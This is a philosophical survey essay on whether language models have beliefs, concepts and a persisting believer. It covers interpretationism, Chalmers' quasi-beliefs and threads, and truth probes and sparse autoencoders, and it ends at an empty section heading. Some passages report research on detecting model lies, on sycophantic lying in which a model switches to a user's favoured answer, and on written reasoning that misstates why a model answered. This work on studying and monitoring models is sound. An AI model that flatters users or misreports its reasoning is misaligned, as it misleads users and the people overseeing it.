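Keeling and Street (2026) add a social test in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball, which he names Wilson. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him, and that each man predicts, without conferring, what Wilson will do given Wilson's state of mind. There is no reason to expect their predictions to agree, because the ball never does anything that would correct either of them. But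 two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check by sending the request.

### Whose concepts the interpreter uses

Someone who says that a model believes Canberra is the capital uses her own concepts, CANBERRA and CAPITAL. She doesn't have to find a matching concept in the model first. Interpretationists hold that if the attribution predicts what the model does, the model has a belief with that content.

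On Fodor's account of publicity, people must share the concept WATER before one generalisation can cover them all. An interpretationist can instead say that they share it because one attribution, in the interpreter's words, fits them all. Davidson compared attributing beliefs to measuring temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same facts with different numbers. The interpreter's sentences serve as the scale, which partly meets Fodor's demand for a common scale for comparing concepts.

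As with Duhau Girola's notion of "similar enough", the drawback is that sharing a concept no longer explains why the generalisation holds. An interpretationist may accept this and leave neuroscience or computer science to explain why the pattern exists.

Some publicity is still required, because interpreters have to share concepts with one another. Two users can't test their predictions about a refusal if they mean different things by "refuse", and a researcher who changes what she means by "capital" halfway through her 100 questions will get a useless result. She must also choose words that suit the agent's point of view, as anyone explaining Oedipus has to. If a model sorted things in a way that no person does, its answers might be regular and still look like noise to her.

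### A professor called Lu

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The chatbot might reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The complete explanation of this reply involves the training text and billions of weights, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. Lederman and Mahowald say it is far easier to explain the reply by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such people. They don't expect better research into models' internals to change this, just as neuroscience hasn't stopped people from using beliefs to predict what their friends will do.

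Even a made-up answer can fit the pattern. If the model states, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its other answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would be useless. If its answers about everything were like that, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. So they can accept much of the sceptic's argument from variation, but they disagree with the sceptic about how much variation there is and how fundamental it is.

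The argument is weak because it compares explanations in terms of beliefs only with explanations in terms of weights. The explanation that the model writes what people usually write about history professors is also easy to use, and it predicts the same list. To tell this explanation apart from one based on beliefs, the user would have to add a fact that makes the usual text wrong, for instance that Lu has lost the ability to read, and see whether the later answers take account of it. Models often do well when a prompt introduces new facts and then asks about their consequences. Lederman and Mahowald cite successes at solving mathematical word problems, keeping track of objects in a story and reasoning about social situations, and those successes are better evidence of beliefs than the list about Lu is.

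Grzankowski and colleagues start from the fact that people already say chatbots know and believe things. They treat this practice as a reason to attribute states that don't require much of their owner, though further evidence could defeat it. They are more cautious about demanding states such as consciousness. Interpretationism gives the practice some support, but also explains how the practice can go wrong. People once explained why objects fall by saying the objects had desires, and that was a bad explanation even when everybody accepted it.

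### The argument from new names

Lederman and Mahowald also argue from the words models produce. They challenge a view they call bibliotechnism, which is based on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and their words get all their meaning from human writing, as a photocopy's words do.

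They first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences. A program that replaces names in existing sentences with other names might print "Plato was born in 1564". Even if nobody had written that sentence before, it would be meaningful (though false), because its words come from human writing and the program preserves the structure of the original sentence. If the program instead picked every word at random and happened to produce the same sentence, only the individual words would be meaningful. Language models reliably turn intelligible training text into intelligible output, so their new sentences can inherit meaning too.

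New names are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did what they asked, nobody had ever used that name for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. In a second example, which they find more powerful, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it. The training text couldn't have referred to those parts, because the picture didn't exist yet.

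On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something with it. If models have intentions, the names they introduce can refer in the usual way. If they don't, either those names refer to nothing or someone else's intentions give them their reference.

The makers' intentions might explain how a model's names refer, just as they explain how a thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred. The explanation might instead be that the user intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever fits the description, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the prompt. They think an appeal to the reader's intentions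 is more promising, though it risks counting too many things as meaningful. If a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before wet days, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't have used an English word.

These replies depend on intuitions about strange cases, and someone who doesn't share those intuitions need not accept the replies. Lederman and Mahowald say that new names provide "some evidence" that models have beliefs and intentions, but have some sympathy with people who would rather deny that the names refer.

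The example also leaves it unclear whether GPT-4 had already decided who Marion Starlight was. Saint-Just and Couthon were also on the Committee of Public Safety, and were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. A user could resample the conversation many times from the point where the name first appears, each time asking who Marion Starlight is. If the answer were always Robespierre, that would suggest something like an intention. If a third of the answers named Saint-Just, it would seem that the model had introduced the name without choosing a particular person and had picked one later. A model that reasons before it answers could write down its choice first, and then the text would show whom it had chosen.

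### Behaviour beyond answering questions

Nearly every theory of belief involves some mixture of internal representations and dispositions to act, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes these one at a time. On representation, Goldstein and Levinstein are confident. They collect five conditions from different theories, and argue that language models meet them all:

- The model's internal states carry information about the world.
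- Those states affect what it writes.
- They combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure matches the structure of what they represent.
- A process of selection, in this case training, produced them.

One of their main examples is a model that was given only lists of moves from the board game Othello. Other researchers trained a second program to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and that program was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

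None of this is strictly necessary for an interpretationist, who doesn't require a belief to correspond to any particular thing inside the system. What interpretationism does need is the other half, stable dispositions to act, and there Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm verdict. They ask for more than Lederman and Mahowald do. A list of facts about Lu shows that a model's statements hang together, but the woman's belief about rain also makes her pick up an umbrella. An agent that books travel or repairs software gives an interpreter more of this kind to work with than a chatbot that only answers questions. (Goldstein and Lederman have also written an interpretationist guide to what ChatGPT wants.)

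Schwitzgebel's superficialism is a similar view. It holds that whether something has a belief depends only on surface facts, such as how it acts and would act. Interpretationism and behaviourism are both versions of superficialism. Schwitzgebel's own version needs no interpreter, because dispositions count whether or not anyone uses them to predict anything. If an agent correctly says that a museum closes on Mondays and then books a Monday visit, Schwitzgebel can call this an in-between case of belief, like that of the man with the teabag.

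Superficialists can also disagree about what counts as surface behaviour. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is text, so it looks like behaviour, but a user may never see it.

### Beliefs with a prefix

A programmer may want to know whether a coding agent thinks it is writing for Linux or for Windows, because that affects which libraries it uses. She doesn't need a theory of belief, and arguing about whether software can believe anything would only delay her.

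*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, uses the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, under a suitable scheme of interpretation, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is defining only quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. It would therefore be a mistake to use the term to imply that models have only imitations of beliefs.

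Quasi-beliefs still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible, then other things being equal it will give that solution. This has the same form as Fodor's generalisation about the woman and her umbrella. But Chalmers admits that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

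Chalmers argues that a model needs only a core of consistency to be interpretable, against the possible objection that models are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. A model has no quasi-belief about a topic on which its answers are inconsistent, but it can still have quasi-beliefs about other topics. On this view, the waffle example would show only that ChatGPT had no quasi-belief about waffles.

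Some readers object to the prefix "quasi-" because it suggests a weaker version of what people have, and may hide how differently models fail. Someone who knows a file is in a certain folder will look there, tell a colleague where it is and be puzzled if it disappears. A model might do two of these things perfectly and get the third wrong in a way no person would. It might also behave like a believer in every setting anyone has tried and then fail bizarrely in the next. These readers would prefer a separate description for each context, listing which of the usual consequences of belief hold there.

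The definition can account for part of this, because a model has no quasi-belief where the interpretation fails. But if we learn the limits of the core only when a prediction fails, we are again fitting beliefs to behaviour afterwards. Anyone who uses the term should therefore say in advance in which settings a quasi-belief should hold. Attributing quasi-beliefs context by context also has a drawback, since a state that we can attribute in only one setting won't explain much.

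Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, holds that lasting preferences are rare in language models, though Claude's concern for animal welfare seems to persist across conversations. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. He argues that anything a single prompt can reverse is better described as a "hyper-contextual prediction" than as a psychological state, and he suggests saying that models predict and steer rather than believe and desire. His argument is strongest if the same believer is present before and after the prompt.

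### Candidates for the believer

A model's weights are only numbers, and they do nothing until a machine runs them. This counts against treating the weights as the believer, although they are the natural candidate, since people say that "Claude" or "GPT-4" believes something. A hardware instance, a copy of the model running on particular machines, does produce behaviour, but each one handles many people's conversations, and a service may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines.

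A virtual instance, which is a single running copy of the model hosted by different machines at different times, avoids this. Chalmers compares such virtual things to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many servers maintain the cart, but it is a real cart for the customer's purposes. However, a company can switch a conversation to another model halfway through, and the user may feel she is still talking to the same partner.

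Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, one continuing conversation. In his definition, which Congdon quotes, each step of the conversation is handled by some hardware instance. An instance succeeds an earlier one if it receives the earlier one's conversation history, including the latest question and answer. A thread is a series of steps linked by this succession, which works rather like memory. Congdon accepts this up to a point but suspects it overstates the continuity. In principle, software could alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and he expects the text would still make sense. He would tie the believer, if there is one, to the production of each token.

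The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that someone talking to a language model has no lasting conversation partner, because ten steps of a conversation may take place in ten data centres, connected only by a transcript. He imagines a doctor telling a patient that she will have "the same doctor" at every appointment because each new doctor will receive full notes, a claim nobody would accept.

The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that the comparison leaves out too much. Two doctors have different brains and different pasts, while two copies of a model have the same weights and, once they have the transcript, the same text. The essay relies on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, whatever causes them. Birch also argues that the model's state at one step doesn't determine its state at the next closely enough.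 But someone who writes down "pizza, 50%; walk, 10%" and lets a random draw decide is still the same person if the draw picks the walk.

A chatbot normally answers as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Keeling and Street think that if interpretationism is true, this character has beliefs of its own. They also think it exists in the exchange between user and model, so it doesn't matter how many machines take part. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill one after another.

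Keeling and Street don't think every character has beliefs. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons, one as a queen and the other as a bard, we could explain the game by the queen's desires. But the players' own beliefs and desires explain it just as well, and also explain what happens when someone breaks character to argue about the rules, so we don't need to count the characters as two additional minds. Keeling and Street see no mind behind a chatbot's character that could explain its behaviour in the way the players' minds explain the game. They cite evidence that, outside ordinary dialogue, models trained as assistants still behave much like models with only pretraining, and produce text that psychology doesn't help to explain.

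A persona might also have a basis inside the model, such as a pattern of internal activity that recurs whenever the model behaves in a certain way. Keeling and Street mention research suggesting that models represent characters, including the default assistant, as directions in the space of their internal activity. They regard a character that has not appeared in any conversation as only a potential mind. Someone who identified the believer with the recurring pattern could instead say that the same persona appears in many conversations.

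### One model, two shapes of the Earth

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot what shape the Earth is, and it says the Earth is round. In a separate conversation with the same model, Ben first tells it to play a flat-earther and then asks the same question. It says the Earth is flat.

| Believer | What has happened | What this choice costs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer has contradicted itself, unless it was pretending to Ben | Few beliefs survive every possible prompt |
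| A hardware instance | One believer may hold both beliefs at once, if the same machines serve Ana and Ben | The belief moves when the conversation does |
| A virtual instance | Two believers disagree | A believer ends if the company switches models |
| A thread | Two believers disagree | There are vast numbers of believers, and many last for one answer |
| A character | An assistant and a flat-earther disagree | A thinly described character may have no beliefs, and a sudden change of role may end a believer |
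| A persona with an internal basis | Two personas disagree, or one persona was pretending to Ben | Behaviour alone may not show which persona is present |

A chatbot that says the Earth is flat may be pretending. Suppose Ben says that the game is over and asks for help with his daughter's geography homework, and the chatbot now explains that the Earth is round. The best explanation is that something believed the Earth was round all along and was playing a part. Keeling and Street reason this way about the queen and the bard, and here the same reasoning counts against treating the flat-earther as a believer. The one pretending could be the assistant character, playing a second character on request, rather than the weights.

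If the chatbot stays in the role whatever Ben asks, pretence explains nothing about its behaviour that a sincere belief wouldn't. Even then, the flat-earther character may have too little detail to count as having beliefs. Keeling and Street say that when a user writes only "You are a pirate", the instruction and the fact that the model continues text may explain the pirate talk as well as any belief could.

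On their view, a character that changes gradually over a long conversation can remain the same believer, as a child does while growing up, but a prompt that transforms it abruptly may replace it with a new one. This gives them an answer to Congdon, because if the villain is a different believer, nobody's beliefs have reversed. But the answer is a little too convenient. If every sudden reversal counts as a new believer, no believer can ever reverse suddenly, and the theory is protected from counterexamples in the same way as when someone explains the waffles by a change of mind. We need a way to count believers that doesn't depend on whether their answers agree.

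Conversation history settles where one thread ends and another begins, which gives grounds for treating threads as separate believers. But if Ben asks about the Earth first and assigns the role later, the same thread says "round" and then "flat". Unless the thread was pretending, this view implies that it changed its mind for no reason.

### From constancy to sharing

If threads are the believers, Ana's thread can believe that the Earth is round and Ben's that it is flat without either being inconsistent. But the two threads disagree only if they are thinking about the same planet and mean the same thing by "flat". Whether they do depends on whether two believers share the same concepts, whereas if the model were the believer, the question would be whether it keeps its concepts from one occasion to the next.

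On some accounts of what it takes to share a concept, the two threads easily share the concept of the Earth. Both use the same public language, so "Earth" refers to the same planet in both. They also run on the same weights, which gives them much more in common than two people have, and experiments can test how far the answers of different instances of one model agree. Holism generally makes concepts hard to share, and it does so here. Ben's flat-earther thinks that the Earth has an edge and that photographs from space are fakes, so a strict holist would say that it has a different concept of the Earth and that the two threads don't disagree.

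Onofri's account has a particular problem with threads. Ana's thread contains no information about Ben's, so nothing links their thoughts directly. Any chain between them would have to run through people, such as Ana and Ben discussing their conversations, or through the model's training text. The Schroeters' traditions seem better suited to this case, since both threads adopt the public use of the word "Earth".

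Fodor's argument from explanation also applies to threads. When Ana opens a new conversation and expects the chatbot to say that the Earth is round, she can't rely on what this believer did before, because the thread has only just begun. Like the neighbour who meets a stranger and has to go by what thirsty people generally do, she relies on a generalisation, in her case about the threads of one model. On Fodor's view, that generalisation holds only if the threads share the concepts it mentions. So if we count each thread as a separate believer, different answers in different threads don't make the model inconsistent, but anyone who wants to predict the next conversation still needs the answers to agree.

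A commenter on pauldfr's blog suggests that much talk of personas and role play comes from mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs that belongs to the whole model, when we should assign beliefs to separate agents, roughly one per conversation. That may be right about role play, but it doesn't explain why the agents in nearly every conversation will name Canberra as the capital of Australia. The obvious explanation is that they all have the same weights.

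### Believers that last for one answer

If Ana closes the chat window after her question, her thread has lasted only a few seconds. Whatever the thread believed seems to explain nothing beyond its one answer. On Dennett's test, a single yes or no has no pattern, because no description of it is shorter than the answer.

An interpretationist can reply that what a system believes depends on what it would do as well as what it does. Someone who dies a minute after learning that it is raining still believed it, because she would have taken an umbrella. We can check this for a thread by returning to the moment after the first answer and asking different follow-up questions, such as whether a ship can sail off the edge, why the sun sets, or how to plan a voyage round the world. If the answers are consistent, the thread had a rich set of dispositions even though it was short-lived.

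The checking creates further threads, each continuing the same history. This is compatible with Parfit's view that what matters in survival can hold between one person and two successors. But then all our evidence about Ana's believer comes from its successors, and we can learn about the believer only by assuming that they resemble it.

Those dispositions also depend more on the weights than on the few lines Ana typed, and any new conversation with the same opening would have them. That is a reason to attribute the belief about the Earth to something that outlasts her conversation, perhaps the assistant persona, and to attribute to the conversation only beliefs that depend on its own history, such as the belief that Ana has asked about the Earth. However, one persona that appears in a million conversations would produce exactly the same text as a million separate believers that think alike.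 An interpretationist who wants to choose between them on the evidence would have to look at what produces the behaviour.

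## The case that beliefs must be states inside the model

Two chatbots could give the same answers for different reasons. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, one might use stored information about Canberra, while the other imitates what people usually write after that question. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that carries content and plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so on their view only the first chatbot has a belief. They can also deny that an enormous lookup table has beliefs, because each reply is stored in its own entry and no single state helps produce all the replies about Canberra.

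We can usually find out what people believe without looking inside their heads. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of someone who regularly invests in the stock market. She evidently expects prices to rise, even if she never says so. An economist could also find out whether she thinks rain or snow is more likely tomorrow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows.

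Offering a language model money won't reveal what it believes, because it has no use for money. If a user asks what it believes, it will probably give the kind of answer its training favoured, without consulting any record of its own states. Clever prompting doesn't solve this problem, because every prompt is just more text for the model to respond to.

Part of this argument is out of date. When the same two philosophers wrote *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), they could say that models did no long-term planning and only produced probabilities for tokens. Today's agents do much more, which makes pure imitation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Researchers can also read every number inside a model, change any of them, and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

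### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that tries to tell from the activations alone whether the text has some property. To build one for truth, researchers go through four steps:

1. They run the model on thousands of statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
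2. They record the vector at or near the end of each statement, because only the last tokens have received information from the earlier ones.
3. They adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels.
4. They test it on statements that it has not met before.

The probe never receives the words themselves. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

where $h$ is the recorded vector, $w$ is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and $w \cdot h$ is the sum of their products. To take a made-up case with only two numbers, let $w$ be (2, −1). A statement with the vector (1.5, 0.5) gives $w \cdot h = 2.5$, so the probe rates it 92% likely to be true. One with the vector (−1, 1) gives −3, or about 5%. In a real model $h$ has thousands of numbers, but the idea is the same. The weights pick out a direction, and the further a statement's vector lies along it, the more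 confidently the probe classes the statement as true. Researchers call this a truth direction.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model believes anything. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but his uncle doesn't believe them.

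### Four conditions for a belief

To close this gap, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on topics where the model ought to know the answer | Apply a probe to settled facts, such as which country a city is in |
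| Coherence | The states fit together logically and survive rewording | Compare the results for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The model marks truth in the same way on every subject | Train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about numbers |
| Use | The state helps to determine what the model writes | Alter the state and see whether the answers change to match |

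Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs to a model to explain its successes, and false beliefs wouldn't explain them. But researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, which are also the ones that most people accept and that anyone can check online. A probe that detected only whether most people accept a statement would therefore pass the test.

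Researchers can check coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities of the two should add up to one. Dies and colleagues found little exact coherence in the models they studied, but they treat the departures as something to measure rather than a reason to stop talking about beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate what it means for a model to use a belief with a prompt about someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could push the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. Such tests are harder to interpret than tests of grammar, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. In a grammar test, changing "people" from plural to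 singular should make "is" more probable than "are". True beliefs would help a model that was trying to deceive someone, but it would write something different from an honest model.

### Uniformity and keeping a concept

Uniformity is similar to the requirement that an agent keep the same concepts from one occasion to the next. If a model marked truth one way for cities and another way for numbers, a researcher who had learned to read its beliefs about cities would have to start again with numbers. A generalisation about what the model does when it believes something would also need a separate version for each subject. Similar problems would arise if its concept WATER differed between a question about cooking and a question about rivers.

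Uniformity concerns the attitude (whether the model treats a statement as true), though, while constancy concerns the concepts in the statement. A model could have a single truth direction and still represent Canberra in unrelated ways in a geography quiz and a flight booking. Coherence partly fills this gap, since it requires the state to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

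A model's weights are fixed, so the same text will produce practically the same activations next week. A useful test of stability therefore has to change the surrounding text. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some of a model's beliefs should perhaps survive new information during a conversation, but they leave this open and doubt that attributing beliefs always requires stability over time. Explaining a single answer may not require it, but Fodor's example of the lecture invitation does, because the intention has to last from the phone call to the airport.

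A model that failed the uniformity requirement might still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it could track the truth piecemeal. They want uniformity partly so that interpreters can use a probe trained on known facts to find out what the model believes about questions whose answers nobody knows.

### The early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and reported good accuracy on subjects left out of a probe's training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. Their probes classified 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly after training only on other subjects.

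They then tried negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37 to 41%, worse than chance. They trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes got only 53 to 60% of the negated facts right. The original probes had apparently found something that correlates with truth in sentences without "not".

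A second method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It gives the probe pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains it to keep the following quantity small, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its outputs for the two:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the probe's loss penalises probabilities for a sentence and its negation that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. But a probe can achieve a loss of zero by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version the adjustment didn't work, and accuracy was between 50 and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. The method relies on coherence alone, which isn't enough to identify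 truth because too many other properties are also coherent.

### What newer probes find

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer a partial explanation of why probes fail on negated statements. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 32 layers, and scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranked the false statement higher. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities scored nearly 1 on such statements and nearly 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both. The early layers seem to represent whether a sentence contains "not" before the model has computed whether the sentence is true. This can't fully explain the failure Levinstein and Herrmann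 found, because they used late layers, though they also used an older model and a different kind of probe.

Probes trained on simple facts also failed on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, whereas one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. So the model's activations contained the information, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

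The text around a statement also affected the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. Directions found with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another. Whether the prompt asks the model to judge a statement therefore seems to matter much more than how the request is worded. This is a problem for using probes on ordinary conversations, where nobody asks the model to judge each sentence.

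Results for larger models are more encouraging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction (for example, that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor). A probe trained on any one of these domains worked well on the other four.

Probes trained on the other kinds of truth did not work on what the paper calls sycophantic lying, scoring about 0.55 at detecting it. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note saying that the user had, for example, a PhD in mathematics and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. But a mathematician's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind, in which case a truth probe would be right not to flag the answer as a lie.

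Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement together, including sycophantic lies, and it worked on all of them. They conclude that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, and that earlier researchers were partly right whether they argued for one truth direction or several.

The general direction did badly on use, however. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Shifts along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while shifts along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. The effects are small, and a test made up of factual questions favours directions found with factual statements. Still, the direction that best satisfied uniformity may be something that an observer can extract but the model doesn't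 rely on.

A probe's score also needs to be compared with the score a classifier gets from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. They trained the probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and tested them on Spanish words and their English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.49. This gap is hard to explain unless the activations carry something about truth. But when Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" and tested them on "smaller than", the scores were 0.07 for a model with 13 billion weights and 0.55 for one with 70 billion. The wording-only classifier scored 0 and the smaller model's probe did almost as badly, presumably because the number words that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than"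 statement false.

As of 2026, accuracy on simple facts is well supported, and uniformity is considerable but has clear gaps. Use has the least evidence, and that evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading chatbots.

### Logging a model's attitudes

Truth probes concern a model's beliefs, but explaining its behaviour also requires its desires and intentions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a research programme that would explain what AI systems do by finding all three in their internal workings. Its most ambitious aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would keep a running list of a model's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself.

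Chalmers explains why a list of active concepts wouldn't be enough to identify a model's beliefs and goals. If KILL and HUMANS are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war to start.

No log of a model's attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on. Chalmers suggests leaving out standing attitudes and recording only those active at the time, which would be in the activations.

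Existing methods go only part of the way towards finding beliefs and goals inside a model. Researchers have edited a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The change was tied to particular words and worked in only one direction, so it fell short of coherence. Other researchers have combined probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country to read off from a model that Greg lives in Italy. The reasoning that many models write out before answering is already in sentences, but it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer and leaves a good deal out. None of these methods yet reveals much about goals, and Chalmers expects the programme to take decades.

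When a model's verdict depends on the prompt, he thinks the model makes different judgements at different times, and a working log could test this. If two samples contradicted each other while the log recorded one judgement throughout, the random choice of tokens would have caused the contradiction. If the logged judgement changed with the prompt's wording, the sceptic would be right about that topic.

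### The objection that probes need behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that interpretability methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes. One worry is that researchers find the concepts they look for. Probes of Othello-playing models gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the squares as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's.

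Their main worry concerns acceptance, a state that resembles belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. For example, a builder drawing up a budget may accept that the roof will need replacing, although she thinks it probably won't and would bet against it if a friend asked. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on the evidence and stay the same across settings.

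An accepted claim could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions reasonably well, since it can be accurate, fit with other accepted claims, concern any subject and guide what the model writes. Friedman and Duede say that to tell acceptance from belief, an observer has to change the stakes and the evidence and watch what happens. They would start with behaviour because, in a comparison they borrow from neuroscientists, nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They would vary the model's instructions, the prompt, the tools available to it and the earlier conversation.

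This is a good objection to inferring a model's beliefs by probing it on a list of isolated sentences. It is weaker against internal methods in general, because a researcher can vary the stakes and read the probe each time. If the builder were a language model, its answers about the roof would change between the budget and the bet, and a probe might show whether anything inside had changed too. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already requires an effect on behaviour, and Friedman and Duede want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests. They disagree mostly about which kind of evidence should come first. There is a strong case for starting with behaviour, since without it nobody would know what role the internal state is supposed to play. But behaviour alone can't distinguish the two chatbots that both say "Canberra".

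### Are a model's concepts separate units?

Probes find only what researchers have trained them to find, but a sparse autoencoder can pick out candidates that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network that learns to reproduce a model's activations after passing them through a very wide middle layer, where a penalty allows only a few units to be active at once. Many of these units respond to something recognisable. Anthropic's researchers found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Researchers call such units, or the corresponding directions in the model, features.

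Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether features undermine his earlier view that language models treat meaning holistically. A model's vectors place words with similar meanings close together, which suggests that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Features suggest instead that a word's meaning may be made up of parts. The meaning of "king" might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader", and when a text describes a child getting a toy lion, the model might remove "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly". If so, a model could keep a concept while much else changed, and holism would be less of a threat, in the model's case, to publicity, the idea that different thinkers can share the same concepts.

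Grindrod thinks that features are not such building blocks. In his view, it proves little that they can be added up to reproduce the activations. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, the strips could be put back together into words, but no strip would be part of a word's meaning. His random sample of features from a small Google model included features for roofing materials and for aviation regulations and pilot credentials. The largest autoencoders have tens of millions of features, which is more than the number of words the features are supposed to build.

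The sparsity penalty also distorts the features that autoencoders learn. It can lead an autoencoder that already has a feature for "Lily" to learn another for "women's names other than Lily". A larger autoencoder may replace separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for "blue square".

Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, not beneath it. His only condition is that it must be possible to count them. There is always a third direction between any two, but he sees no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

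His case against building blocks is convincing, but it doesn't establish holism. He notes that the flat list of features an autoencoder produces looks rather like Fodor's atomism, on which each concept has its content independently of the rest. And if the list depends on the size of the autoencoder, finding a feature for water in two contexts is only modest evidence that the model uses one concept WATER in both.

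### Do separately trained models match?

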